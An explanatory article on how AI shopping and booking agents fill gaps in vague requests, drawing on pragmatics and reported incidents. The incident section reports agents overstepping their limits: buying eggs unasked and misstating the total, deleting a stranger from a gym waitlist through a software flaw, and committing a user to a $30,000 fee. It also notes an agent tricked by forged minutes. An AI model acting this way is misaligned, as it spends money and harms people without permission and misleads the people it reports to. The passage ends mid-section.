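# Silent assumptions and literal readings in shopping and booking instructions given to AI agents

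## What a shopping or booking request leaves out

An AI shopping or booking agent is a program that takes an instruction in ordinary language and carries it out with real merchants. It uses a large language model to search shops and travel sites, compare results, fill in the order form and, in some products, pay. The person it acts for is called the principal. People tend to instruct these agents as they would a colleague, in a sentence or two that leaves out most of what the order needs. The agent has to settle the rest. It can fail by filling a gap with a detail nobody gave and not mentioning it, or in the opposite way, by following the wording of the instruction but missing its obvious purpose.

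### One request and the form behind it

An assistant who knew the traveller could probably act on the request "Book me a cheap hotel near the conference next Friday", but a booking system could not.

| What the booking needs | What the request offers |
|---|---|
| A check-in date | "next Friday", which different speakers use for different dates |
| A number of nights | nothing |
| Guests and rooms | "me", which suggests one of each |
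| A price limit | "cheap" |
| A place, and a distance from it | "near the conference", without the conference's name |
| A refundable or non-refundable rate | nothing |
| Permission to pay | "book", perhaps |

Only some of these gaps stop an order. In Booking.com's documentation for outside developers, the guide *search for available properties* lists four things that every search must include: the booker, the check-in date, the check-out date and the guests. A second page, *List available accommodation*, requires the booker's country and a check-out between 1 and 90 days after check-in. A third, *Booking.com Demand API (3.2)*, requires a number of adults and a number of rooms. The agent therefore has to enter a length of stay and a number of rooms, even though the traveller never mentioned either.

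On the page *bulk availability*, free cancellation is an optional request filter, and Booking.com by default returns the cheapest available product at each hotel. An agent that never considers cancellation therefore gets whichever cancellation policy comes with the cheapest room, often a strict one. This gap is more dangerous than the missing check-out date because no error message appears.

An agent has to turn vague words like "near" and "cheap" into numbers that the words themselves don't specify. The sample request in Emerging Travel's *search by geo coordinates*, a hotel supplier's guide for developers, gives the place as a latitude and longitude and the distance as a radius of 150. Glama's *amadeus hotel search*, which describes a search tool for AI agents, has a sample call with the price range "100-300". One missing detail can also depend on another. According to Kayak's *Hotels Search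 API*, a search without dates returns hotels but no availability or rates, so an agent cannot find out which hotel is cheap until it has settled the dates of the stay.

The date is also ambiguous, because "next Friday" could be the day of check-in or the day of the conference. If the conference opens on Friday morning, a traveller from another city needs a room on Thursday night.

No search form has a field for permission to pay. "Book" sounds like permission to spend a reasonable amount, while "find" does not. Even so, one early agent bought a dozen eggs for $31 when its user had only asked it to find them. Developers call a recorded permission to spend, together with its limits, a mandate.

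### What agents do in late 2026

OpenAI announced dots, its always-on personal agents, in *Introducing dots* in September 2026. By December, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot could reserve a table through OpenTable, order groceries through Instacart and check out on a shop's website, with the user approving every purchase. Payment goes through ChatGPT Wallet. CIOL's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Lets AI Agents Make Purchases* (2026) reports that the user sees the merchant, the selected items, the total and the payment card, then approves with a face or fingerprint scan or another security check. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) had already said that Operator, an earlier browsing agent, should ask for approval before submitting an order.

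Google leaves more of the choices to the user. Byers (2026), in *3 new ways to plan and book travel in Search*, describes hotel booking in AI Mode, Google's conversational search. The traveller describes the trip, gets a list of hotels, picks the room type, reviews the cancellation policy and pays with Google Pay. The traveller therefore sees the room type and refund terms, two details missing from the hotel request, before paying.

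A writer for the travel magazine Afar tried two agents in November 2026 on a flight from Washington to Cancún. Google's Gemini agent clicked through Google Flights for 21 minutes and found a $767 fare. It stopped to ask for the traveller's details, filled them in, and stopped again to ask whether to proceed. Muse, Meta's agent, found a fare $138 lower in three minutes, then asked whether the writer was ready to book and, if so, for passport and contact details. The writer had given specific dates and baggage rules, more detail than the hotel request gives. Both agents stopped for personal details, which no program can plausibly guess, so a test like this is little evidence of whether an agent would stop to ask for something easy to guess, such as the number of nights.

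Few people want AI to buy things without their approval. The marketing-technology company Zeta surveyed 2,000 American adults who already use AI for shopping, according to The Paypers' *Zeta survey on AI holiday shopping*. For holiday gifts within a budget, 9% would let AI buy without reviewing each purchase, 50% would let it buy if they approved each purchase first, and 40% would rather complete the purchase themselves. But products are moving towards less review. OpenAI expects users eventually to approve purchases in advance, within limits on spending, category or time, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*. Walmart already lets customers cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200, as Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) notes.

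### The terms, applied to the hotel

A request is underspecified if it leaves open a detail that the agent must settle before it can complete the order. In a hotel booking, the number of nights is such a detail. Refundability is another, even if the form does not require a choice, because every reservation comes with some cancellation policy. Whether the room is on a high floor is not, because the agent can complete the booking without deciding this. By this standard, nearly every request a person would naturally make is underspecified, and the person is not at fault for making it.

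A default is the value that applies when nobody has given one. Educative's *hotel search api*, a course page on the hotel search of the travel-technology company Amadeus, says that if a program sends no check-in date, the search uses the current date in Greenwich Mean Time. An agent that dropped "next Friday" would get offers for tonight or, if the traveller were in San Francisco in the evening, for tomorrow night. Defaults also determine the order of results. When a search covers a country or region, Booking.com ranks the results by popularity unless the developer chooses another sorting method, so an agent that picks the first hotel may not get a cheap one.

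A silent assumption is a detail that the agent fills in and acts on without telling the principal. Suppose the agent books and pays for a non-refundable one-night stay for two adults, then reports "Your hotel for Friday is booked". The principal has no reason to suspect that the agent guessed the number of guests, the length of the stay or the type of rate. The sample requests of both Booking.com and Emerging Travel also specify two adults.

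A stated assumption is a detail that the agent supplies itself but reports while the principal can still correct it. The agent could settle on the same values and write: "I have one night for two adults at a non-refundable rate. Is that right, or should I change something before I pay?" The guess about two adults is no better than before, but the principal can now fix it with a short reply instead of ending up with the wrong booking. Mentioning the non-refundable rate for the first time in the confirmation, after payment, doesn't count because the principal learns of the assumption too late to correct it.

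A literal reading satisfies the words of a request but ignores their evident purpose. Suppose a traveller asks an agent for a hotel near a conference, and the agent finds one that is 400 metres away in a straight line but across a harbour, a forty-minute drive from the venue. The hotel is near the conference, but the traveller wanted to get there easily, and anyone who heard the request would have understood that. Linguists call a meaning that a speaker conveys without stating it an implicature.

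A hard constraint is a condition that an acceptable purchase must meet, while a preference can give way to another preference. The date is almost certainly a hard constraint here, since a bargain for the following week is useless. "Cheap" and "near" look more like preferences, because the traveller would probably pay $15 more to avoid a long walk. But if the traveller's employer reimburses hotels only up to $180 a night, and the agent doesn't know this, the price is a hard constraint too, even though the request is worded the same way.

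### Too much inference and too little

Both failures are mistakes about what to infer from a request. The agent in the second-adult case inferred something that neither the words nor the situation supported, while the other agent, in the case of the hotel across the harbour, missed something that the situation plainly supported.

The obvious fix for one of these failures makes the other worse. If a developer tells the agent to add nothing that the principal did not say, that removes the second adult, but it also discourages the agent from working out that a person attending a conference needs to be able to get there. Telling the agent to use common sense and get on with the job helps in the harbour case but invites more guesses about guests, nights and refunds. Making the agent more or less cautious across the board therefore will not fix both failures. The agent has to draw the inferences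 that the situation supports and either report or ask about the rest.

One booking can involve both a silent assumption and a literal reading, and the same word can lead to either. If a traveller asks for a "cheap" hotel, an agent makes a silent assumption when it sets a limit of $100, rejects a good hotel at $105 and never mentions the limit. It reads "cheap" literally when it adds no limit of its own and books the lowest price in the city, even if that is a bunk in a twelve-bed dormitory listed as a hotel and the traveller needs somewhere to hang a suit.

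Agents make other mistakes that can look similar on the receipt. An agent might report a false product fact, such as that a room has free cancellation when the hotel's page states the opposite. Anyone can catch this by reading the page, without knowing what the traveller wanted. An agent might also fail in execution, by choosing the right date but clicking the neighbouring square in the calendar, or by believing that it has finished an order that never went through. CIOL points out that a user who has approved a payment still needs the merchant's confirmation that the order exists. Failures of execution show up when someone compares what the agent meant to do with what happened on the site. Neither check catches silent assumptions or literal readings, because every statement about the hotel can be true and every click can land where the agent intended, and the booking can still differ from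 what the traveller wanted.

Overall success rates combine all of these. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports a trial in which Visa sent 22 agents on 15 shopping trips each to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Only 57% of the trips ended in a purchase that matched the shopper's needs or at least a suitable suggestion. Many agents misunderstood preferences or did not know what to ask, such as whether the television had to work for gaming. Misreadings therefore account for some of the failed trips, but how many cannot be determined from the overall rate. Visa sells payment services for agents, so it has a commercial interest in how people see the problem.

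### Why a purchase raises the stakes

When a chatbot recommends the wrong hotel, the traveller loses only a minute. She reads the answer, sees on the map that the hotel is in the wrong place and asks again before paying for anything. An agent that makes the booking takes over some or all of these steps, so she has fewer or no chances to notice the mistake.

When an agent buys the wrong thing, the user cannot always get the money back. Afar's writer compares a grocery cart that contains some unwanted sauerkraut with a non-refundable ticket to Lansing, Michigan (LAN), for someone who wanted to fly to Los Angeles (LAX). It is not settled who pays for such a mistake. Kahn (2026), in *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them*, reports on an industry panel in June 2026, where Courtney Robinson of the finance platform Akoya said that companies were negotiating liability case by case,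 with no standard for purchases the user did not intend. Another panellist, Matt Maher, expected that a customer whose agent bought the wrong blazer would complain to the shop and want a refund, whatever the terms and conditions said. That may work for a blazer, which the shop can resell, but a hotel cannot resell a room for a night that has passed.

The principal also tends to see the result late, because agents such as dots work in the background, which is much of their appeal. The approval screen shows the merchant, the items, the total and the card, which is enough to catch a $900 room. It does not show the hotels that the agent discarded or the details that it guessed, so a principal who glances at a plausible total and approves it may accept a silent assumption without knowing. Spending caps have a similar limit. A $150 room for the wrong night fits under a $200 cap, and the traveller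 may only find out at the reception desk.

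## Reported errors by shopping and booking agents

Since early 2025, journalists and developers have described a handful of cases in which an agent bought or booked something its principal did not want. Two questions help to sort them. Did the agent add a detail or permission that nobody gave, and act on it before the principal could object? Did it follow the wording of the request but miss its purpose? The questions are independent, so a case can get a yes to both or to neither. The first question includes permissions because four of the six cases below depend on what the agent was allowed to do.

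### A dozen eggs for $31.43

In February 2025 the columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's Operator to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered" and gave it his address. He writes in The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025) that he also logged it in to his grocery delivery accounts, where his credit cards were saved. Operator found eggs for $5.99 on a site called Mercato, which had a $20 minimum order. Fowler said it could add more eggs to check the final price, but it switched to Instacart instead. He walked away from his computer, and a few minutes later his credit card app alerted him to a purchase.

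| Part of the order | Price |
|---|---|
| A dozen large white eggs | $13.19 |
| Delivery fee | $7.99 |
| Service fees | $4.00 |
| Tip | $3.00 |
| Priority fee | $3.00 |
| Bag fee | $0.25 |
| Total | $31.43 |

Operator reported the purchase only after making it and gave the total as $19.68, which was $11.75 too low. OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. It said it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations" and had begun to tighten the confirmation requirement.

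OpenAI already had evidence of this weakness by January 2025. Its *Operator System Card* (2025) describes a test on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action, in which Operator asked for confirmation 92% of the time when it needed to. It skipped about one necessary confirmation in twelve, although the rate for purchases alone may have been different. Willison (2025), in *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*, quotes a leaked copy of Operator's standing instructions, which require it to ask for a final confirmation before submitting a purchase. When OpenAI later rebuilt Operator on a newer model, o3, it added training data on when to ask.

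Fowler asked Operator to find eggs, but it bought them, so it clearly assumed a permission he had not given. It also did not read his request literally, because an agent looking for the cheapest delivery has no reason to pay $3 for priority.

The price is less absurd than it looks. Fowler would have needed four cartons to reach Mercato's minimum with eggs alone, at $23.96 before any delivery fee. The Instacart order would have cost $25.43 without the tip and the priority fee. If Operator had reported that a dozen eggs would cost about $25 delivered, it would have done roughly what Fowler asked, and he could have chosen to walk to a shop instead.

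### A bikini and a dinner

Annica Benning uses an agent made by the startup Instinct. A 2026 Wall Street Journal article, republished by Mint, describes two mistakes the agent made. In one, Benning had returned a swimsuit and asked the agent to show her alternatives from the same site. The agent chose one and sent her a link to approve it. She says she never approved it, but she received an email confirming the purchase. She attributes this to the order's use of store credit, saying that Instinct sends an approval link for anything bought with a credit card. She could not cancel the order and hoped to return the swimsuit.

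If Benning's explanation is right, the answer to both questions is no. The agent made a choice and asked her about it, as it should have, but the order went through before she answered. The fault was in an approval step that covered one form of payment but not another, so making the agent better at understanding requests would not help. However, Benning is a customer guessing at how the software works. If the agent itself submitted the order without waiting for her reply, then it bought without permission, just as Operator did.

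The other mistake happened in New York, where Benning had the agent handle her dinner reservations. It booked a table for a night when she had other plans and told her that it "went ahead and booked this". The agent had information about those plans. The restaurant charged $50 a head for no-shows, so Benning had the agent cancel the table and ask the restaurant to waive the fee, which it did. The article includes no response from Instinct about either mistake.

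When it booked the dinner, the agent assumed that Benning was free that evening. It followed the literal words of her request by reserving a table but missed its purpose, which was a dinner she could attend. By the time the agent reported the booking, she could avoid the fee only if the restaurant agreed to waive it.

### A speaking slot at Davos

Sebastian Heyneman, a San Francisco startup founder, told an agent from Tasklet, which automates routine business tasks, to get him a speaking opportunity at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The agent got him a slot for $30,000, which he could not afford, according to CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?*, which retells a New York Times report. CBS News does not mention whether he paid any of it.

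Andrew Lee, Tasklet's founder, told CBS News that problems like this can arise when a prompt gives an agent conflicting instructions. He also said his company does not yet recommend using agents for shopping, because they are "fundamentally hard to trust".

On the facts CBS News gives, this is the clearest literal reading of the six. Heyneman asked for a speaking slot and got one, but he obviously wanted a slot he could take up. The agent also seems to have assumed that any price would do. If it accepted the fee on his behalf, it also assumed that it could commit him to $30,000.

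Lee's comment complicates this because it suggests that the prompt contained more than CBS News reported. If Heyneman set a budget but also told the agent to get the slot whatever it took, the agent had two conflicting explicit instructions, and its mistake was to choose between them without asking him. If he set a budget and nothing in the prompt overrode it, the agent disobeyed him.

### A place on a gym waitlist

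An Australian man named Andrew wanted an agent to book gym classes that filled up quickly. He used OpenClaw, open-source software that lets a language model operate other programs, with Anthropic's Claude as the model. The agent soon found a way to book classes weeks further ahead than the gym allowed. When Andrew was fourth on the waitlist for another class, he asked whether the agent could put him first, according to a report by the Australian broadcaster ABC quoted in *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026).

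The agent removed the person who was first on the waitlist, which it could do because the gym's booking software did not check who was cancelling a reservation. Andrew moved up to third. He told the agent to undo the change, but it couldn't, so the stranger would have to rejoin at the back of the list. Nobody appears to have told that person, according to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*. Anthropic did not respond to ABC's request for comment, and the company behind the booking software said it does not discuss specific security matters.

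Nobody gave the agent permission to remove another customer. Whether it also read Andrew's request too literally depends on the order of events, and the accounts differ on that. In The Indian Express' *An AI agent was asked to book a gym class* (2026), Andrew asks about his place and the agent then tests whether it can cancel someone else's. According to The Next Web, the agent had cancelled the stranger's place before he asked, so in that version it had no request about the waitlist to take literally.

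The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), the government agency responsible for cyber security, considers the agent's behaviour an example of specification gaming, which means finding a shortcut that technically achieves an objective but conflicts with what the user intended. Schneier, who writes about computer security, compares the agent to a genie. The comparison is not exact, because a genie grants a wish as worded, whereas Andrew asked about the top of the list and ended up third.

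Florian Roth, a security researcher quoted by The Next Web, puts more of the responsibility on Andrew. The gym offered no legitimate way to jump to first place, so in Roth's view Andrew was asking for something that broke the rules. This seems too harsh if Andrew only asked whether the move was possible, since people ask receptionists the same question and expect to hear "no".

In TechRadar's *I thought asking an AI agent to book a gym class*, a journalist responded by adding a sentence to all his prompts. It restricts the agent to the options an ordinary user has and forbids any irreversible action unless the agent asks first. This would have prevented what happened at the gym if the agent had obeyed it. But Operator had a similar instruction from its developer and bought the eggs anyway.

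### A second snowboard

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a marketplace the company ran in December 2025, in which Claude agents traded the belongings of 69 employees. Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and at what prices. The answers went into the instructions for that person's agent, which had $100 to spend. The agents then made deals without consulting anyone.

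When the employees met to exchange the goods, one found that his agent had bought a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. In a post quoted by ForkLog, Anthropic traced the purchase to an "offhand mention" of an interest in skiing. It conceded that a human probably wouldn't have bought the same snowboard twice, but was struck by how accurately Claude had modelled the man's preferences. In a footnote, the company added that it does not think people should deploy agents to trade without human approval.

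In this case the agent did have permission to buy, but it assumed that the employee wanted a snowboard and didn't have one. It judged his taste correctly, but he already owned a snowboard. This may be a common problem for agents that predict preferences well, since people often already own the things they like most. The agent's mistake was not a literal reading, because the employee had never asked for a snowboard.

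### Sorting the cases

| Case | Did the agent add a detail or permission? | Did it meet the words and miss the purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Eggs | Yes, permission to buy | No, it went beyond "find" |
| Bikini | No, if store credit bypassed the approval step | No |
| Dinner | Yes, that the evening was free | Yes |
| Davos | Probably, permission to accept any fee | Yes, unless the prompt set a budget |
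| Gym | Yes, permission to remove a customer | Partly, if the request came first |
| Snowboard | Yes, that he wanted one and had none | No, he had not asked for one |

The table classifies outcomes but doesn't identify their causes. For example, the agent that booked the dinner may have failed to look up Benning's plans, or may have looked them up and ignored them. The answers in the table would be the same in both cases, but a developer would need to fix a different problem in each.

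Agents also make errors that involve neither a silent assumption nor a literal reading, such as reporting a false product fact. In the same week as the egg incident, Fowler asked Operator to look for a cheaper internet plan, and it reported one at $13 a month. Operator had missed a minus sign on the page, which showed a plan that cost $13 less than the $68 he was paying. Fowler noticed the error because the price looked too low.

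Deception can also produce strange purchases. Anthropic put an agent called Claudius in charge of a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal. According to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons*, Claudius approved a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended up more than $1,000 in the red. The journalists twice persuaded it to cut all its prices to zero, once by showing it fabricated minutes of a board meeting. Accepting forged minutes is a mistake about who gave permission, which is a different problem from inventing permission.

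None of the six cases is purely a literal reading. The closest involves Shalini Dinesh, another user in the article that Mint carried, who had Meta's Muse agent organise her son's birthday party and track who was coming. She found that it only recognised clearly affirmative or negative replies, so it did not count a parent's "Oh great, see you there" as a yes. But Muse took the guests' replies too literally rather than Dinesh's instruction.

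The lack of purely literal cases may reflect what makes news more than how agents behave. A surprise charge on a credit card makes a good story. A hotel that is close to the conference but awkward to reach looks like bad luck, so the traveller may never blame the agent.

### Wrong dates and wrong items

None of the six cases involves a wrong quantity or destination, and only the dinner involves a wrong date. Fowler mentions that Operator also got a date wrong on a calendar, but he gives no details.

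Before releasing Operator, OpenAI tested the model without safeguards on 100 prompts that resembled the tasks it expected from users, such as purchases and email management. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Eight would have taken minutes to reverse, and the other five were harder to reverse or possibly severe. Those five included a medication reminder with the wrong date and a food delivery order with the wrong item.

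These two can't be sorted without the prompts, which OpenAI did not publish. Either could be a silent assumption or a failure of execution.

### What such accounts cannot show

News reports don't show how often agents make these mistakes, because nobody counts the orders that went well. Benning says her agent works perfectly 90% of the time, but that is one customer's impression. Anthropic's marketplace experiment recorded 186 deals, and participants were broadly satisfied with how their agents represented them. But Anthropic did not publish a count of unwanted purchases, so the snowboard is only an anecdote. OpenAI reported 13 errors in 100 prompts, which is closer to a failure rate, but the prompts covered email as well as shopping, and the test used an early model without its safeguards. Benchmarks are a better source for failure rates because they give many agents the same tasks.

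The errors in the news are also the ones somebody noticed. Fowler, for example, got an alert from his credit card app within minutes. If an agent silently picks a non-refundable room and the trip goes ahead as planned, the traveller never learns there was a choice. Silent assumptions could therefore be far more common than they appear from these stories, and most of them may be harmless.

It is also unclear what most principals typed, because only the egg story quotes the shopping request in full. Small changes in wording matter. TechRadar's headline gives Andrew's request as a command, "move me to the top of the list". In ABC's version he asked whether it was possible, which an agent could have answered without touching the list. The snowboard story has also changed in the retelling. PYMNTS says the agent "bought back" the snowboard, as if the employee had sold his own, while Anthropic describes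 a duplicate.

To judge what an agent should have understood, a reader would need a log of its actions and all the information it was acting on, including the exact request, saved preferences, earlier messages and its developer's instructions. None of the six accounts provides both. The request alone would not be enough, because an agent may have relevant information that the user did not need to include, as Benning's agent did about her evening plans.

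Some of the people and companies reporting these errors also have a stake in the stories. Andrew works for a company that sells AI products to businesses, and Anthropic chose which anecdotes to publish from its own experiment. The Next Web notes that the technology site Engadget has raised the suspicion that stories about agents going too far are a quiet way of advertising how capable the agents are. This is no reason to dismiss the gym case, but the public account of it began with a blog post by the user himself.

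## What is said and what is meant

In one account of the gym case, Andrew asked whether his agent could put him first on the waitlist. He may have wanted only an answer, or for the agent to do it. "Can you pass the salt?" allows the same two readings, but at a dinner table nearly everyone takes it as a request. Pragmatics, the study of how people use language in context, tries to explain how listeners choose between such readings. Philosophers and linguists developed its theories for conversations between people, but the theories also help to separate the unstated details an agent may reasonably infer from those it merely guesses.

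### Grice's maxims at the shops

The philosopher Paul Grice observed that conversation is usually a joint effort. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), he proposed that people expect each other to contribute whatever the purpose of the conversation requires at that point. He called this the cooperative principle and sorted the more specific rules that follow from it, the maxims, into four groups.

| Maxim | What a speaker should do | A shopping request | What a listener infers |
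|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more | "Get a birthday cake for eight people." | No guest has an allergy, or the speaker would have mentioned it |
| Quality | Say nothing false, and nothing without adequate evidence | "We're out of coffee, so order some." | The speaker has looked in the cupboard |
| Relation | Be relevant | "I need a tent. We're going to Scotland in October." | The tent should keep out rain and cold |
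| Manner | Be clear, brief and orderly | "Find something my father can eat soup out of." | An ordinary bowl won't do |

Grice stated the maxims as if people talked only to exchange information. He admitted that this was too narrow and that the scheme should also cover directing what other people do, as a shopping request does. He saw the same expectations in practical help. Someone who needs four screws to mend a car expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six, and someone who needs sugar for a cake does not expect salt.

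The maxims therefore also apply to what the agent says. A principal who expects a report to include everything she needs to know will conclude from "Your hotel for Friday is booked" that the agent had nothing else to decide. If the agent guessed any details, the report misleads her even though it is true.

### Working out an implicature

Grice coined the term implicature, and Davies (2000) gives an example. One person asks whether there is another pint of milk, and the other replies, "I'm going to the supermarket in five minutes". The first person gathers that there is no more milk now but that there soon will be, although the other person states neither.

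Grice held that a listener must be able to work out a conversational implicature by argument, even if in practice the listener grasps it at once. In the tent example, the argument starts roughly from the fact that the speaker mentioned Scotland in October. The remark would be irrelevant to ordering a tent if it were only news about her holiday, and nothing suggests that she has stopped cooperating. It is relevant if she thinks the destination affects which tent to buy. She knows that the listener can work this out and has done nothing to prevent it, so she means that the tent should suit the weather.

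The argument depends on the words, the maxims, the situation and some background knowledge about Scottish autumns. Grice added that both people must have all of this information and must know or assume that they both have it. An agent is likely to know about the weather in Scotland. It is much less likely to know why the speaker's father has trouble with bowls, though the speaker may have forgotten that the agent doesn't know this. People draw such inferences all the time and are mostly unaware of it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*. This may be why they leave so much out of their instructions, since they don't notice that a detail is missing if any friend would infer it.

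Implicatures are cancellable, which means the speaker can withdraw them without contradicting what she said. She could add, "but the tent is for the children to play in before we leave", which would be odd but not contradictory. The situation can also cancel an implicature, for example if the listener already knows that the family will sleep in a hotel.

An agent can use the cancellation test to separate what its user said from what the agent inferred. If a user writes "Book me a room in Leeds", she can't then deny asking for Leeds without contradicting herself. But she can add that her husband is coming too, so "one guest" was an inference, and the agent should report it as an assumption.

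However, the test does not show that an inference was justified. If the agent decides that she wants a bath rather than a shower, she can also reject that without contradicting herself, but only because she never suggested it. Implicatures can also be vague. Grice accepted that when a remark has several possible explanations, what the speaker implied is equally open. "Scotland in October" might call for a tent that is waterproof, or warm, or easy to put up in the dark. An agent has to buy a particular tent, so it cannot leave this unresolved as a human listener can.

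### One-way or return

Later linguists tried to reduce Grice's maxims to fewer principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* describes two that Stephen Levinson adopted in a form close to Laurence Horn's. Under Levinson's Q principle, speakers say as much as they can, so a listener may infer that they did not intend what they did not mention. Under his I (informativeness) principle, speakers say no more than they must, so a listener may fill in whatever is usual when a phrase is brief. Levinson also kept a version of Grice's maxim of manner, under which unusual wording suggests an unusual situation.

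The standard examples are "He entered a house" and "He broke a finger". Most listeners assume the house is someone else's, because the speaker could have said "his house" but didn't. They assume the finger is his own, because that is the usual case. Shoppers rely on the same contrast. A man who wants "a suit for a wedding" is probably not the groom, while one who wants "a splint for a broken finger" probably needs it in his own size.

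The two principles can also lead to opposite readings of the same order. Suppose a traveller writes, "Book me a flight to Chicago on 12 March". She could easily have written "a return flight", so by the Q principle she wants a one-way ticket. But a trip usually includes the journey home, so by the I principle she wants a return. The agent has to choose one reading to book the flight.

Levinson proposed that the Q principle should generally take priority in such conflicts, which would give her a one-way ticket. Another linguist, Yan Huang, reversed the order, so that the usual filling-in stands unless the speaker's wording contrasts with some alternative. That would probably give her a return. Critics cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy object that neither ranking works in general. Putting Q first makes it hard to explain why the broken finger is his own, and putting the usual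 filling-in first makes it hard to explain why the house is not his. The agent therefore can't use a fixed ranking to decide which ticket to buy. It could decide if it knew that the traveller was moving to Chicago, or if it saw a meeting at home on 14 March in her calendar.

The inference from silence has a deeper problem, which the encyclopedia calls overgeneration. Someone who says "Some athletes smoke" usually implies that not all do, supposedly because she would otherwise have said "All athletes smoke." But "Several athletes smoke" is also stronger than what she said, and nobody takes her to be denying that. By the same reasoning, an agent asked to buy apples would have to rule out green, red, organic and every other kind of apple the customer didn't mention, which would leave none to buy. Grice's theory does not explain how listeners know which omissions are meaningful.

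### Relevance theory

Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson replaced all of Grice's maxims with a single idea, relevance. They define a piece of information as more relevant the more it improves the listener's knowledge, and less relevant the more effort it takes to process. They imagine a doctor who can tell a patient "You are ill", "You have the flu" or "You have the flu or 29 is the square root of 843". The second is the most relevant because it is more informative than the first and just as easy to process, while the third only adds arithmetic for the patient to work through.

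Sperber and Wilson argue that every utterance carries a presumption that it is worth the listener's effort and is the most relevant one the speaker was able and willing to produce. The listener therefore considers the easiest interpretations first and stops at the first one that is relevant enough. The main practical difference from Levinson's account is that a listener in relevance theory need not compare what the speaker said with what she could have said, as a listener applying Levinson's Q principle does. If the traveller to Chicago has always flown out and back, the listener thinks of a return ticket first and considers no other reading.

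Relevance theorists also draw the line between what is said and what is implied in a different place. If someone reports that Alice ran to the edge of a cliff and jumped, most people understand that she jumped off it. The relevance theorist Robyn Carston counts "off the cliff" as part of what the speaker explicitly communicated. By the same reasoning, "get milk" would explicitly communicate "buy milk from a shop and have it delivered to me". This could matter in a dispute over whether an agent followed its instructions, because on Carston's view an instruction can include details that the principal never put into words.

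Critics object that nobody can measure relevance in this sense, and Sperber and Wilson acknowledge this. Mental effort has no unit, and nobody can count improvements in knowledge. The stopping rule may still describe how people listen well, but it would be a risky design for an agent. The reading that takes an agent the least effort may be whatever a sample request or a search form contains, such as two adults, and an agent that stops there has made a silent assumption.

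### Questions that are also requests

Besides filling in missing details, listeners have to decide what the speaker is doing, such as making a statement, asking a question or making a request. The philosopher John Searle argued that a speaker can do more than one of these at once. Someone who says at dinner that the soup needs salt is describing the soup and, by doing so, asking for the salt.

The psychologist Herbert Clark wanted to know how listeners decide which of these meanings to respond to. *Responding to Indirect Speech Acts* (Clark, 1979) reports five experiments in which a 23-year-old woman telephoned a total of 950 merchants around San Francisco, each only once. She said "Hi", asked one question and wrote down the answer word for word.

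In one experiment she called 150 small shops to find out when they closed. She used five different wordings, each with 30 shops.

| Question | Only "yes" or "no" | "Yes" or "no" and the closing time | Only the closing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| What time do you close tonight? | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| Could you tell me what time you close tonight? | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| Would you mind telling me what time you close tonight? | 0% | 23% | 70% |
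| Do you close before seven tonight? | 13% | 57% | 27% |
| I was wondering whether you close before seven tonight? | 3% | 60% | 37% |

When a caller asked merchants "Do you close before seven tonight?", more than four in five told her when they closed, although a yes or no would have answered the question. No one answered "Could you tell me?" with a "yes", because the caller obviously knew that they could. Seven merchants answered "Would you mind?" before giving the time, and six of them said "yes" or something equivalent, which taken literally means that they did mind.

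Small changes in wording affected how often people answered the literal question. When the caller asked bank clerks about the interest on a savings account, 16% did so if she began with "Can you tell me", compared with about a third if she began with "Are you able to tell me". The second phrase is less usual, so it sounds less like a request and more like a genuine question about ability.

Merchants also responded to what they took to be the caller's plan. In another experiment, Clark had her ask 100 liquor merchants whether a particular bottle of bourbon cost more than five dollars. She first told half that she wanted to buy some bourbon and the other half that she had five dollars to spend. Excluding a few misfires, 50% of the first group answered the yes-or-no question, compared with 67% of the second, for whom the five-dollar limit evidently mattered. The difference was barely statistically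 significant.

The effect was much larger when she asked 200 restaurants about payment. Of those that took Master Charge, a credit card of the time, 94% answered "Do you accept Master Charge cards?" with a simple "yes", though all took other cards too. Among restaurants that accepted any credit cards, 54% told her which ones when she asked about "credit cards", and 89% did when she asked about "any kinds of credit cards". Clark argues that a caller who names one card probably owns only that one, while a caller who asks about kinds of card needs to know whether hers are among them. Of the restaurants that took no cards, 38% worked out that she wanted to pay without cash and volunteered that they accepted personal cheques.

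If Andrew's question about the waitlist began with "Can you", by Clark's analysis it was probably a conditional request, meaning a request to do something if it is possible. On this reading, the agent was right to think Andrew wanted to move up. But nothing in his question suggested he wanted the agent to remove a stranger.

The merchants also risked much less than a shopping agent does. A shopkeeper who gives an unwanted closing time wastes a second of the caller's time. Clark suggests that many merchants were unsure what the caller meant, so they answered the question and added the information in case she wanted it. An agent can do the same when it only has to provide information. If a user asks "Could you get me a dozen eggs for under ten dollars?", the agent can answer that it could and give the best price it found. But if the user was only asking, placing the order as well would commit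 her to a purchase she hadn't requested.

In Clark's last example, a stranger on a busy street needs a full sentence to ask for a ride to Grand Central Station, but a passenger getting into a taxi needs only the station's name, because the setting makes the rest clear. "Milk" typed into a grocery app works the same way, because everyone knows what the app is for. The word is less clear in a general-purpose chat, where the user might want a recipe.

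### "Get milk" in numbers

Grice and Levinson describe what a listener should infer but not how confident to be. The Rational Speech Acts model, which grew out of work by Michael Frank and Noah Goodman in 2012, expresses the same reasoning in probabilities. *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation* (Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke, 2026) describes Bayesian models of this kind as quite successful at explaining implicatures, vague words and non-literal language.

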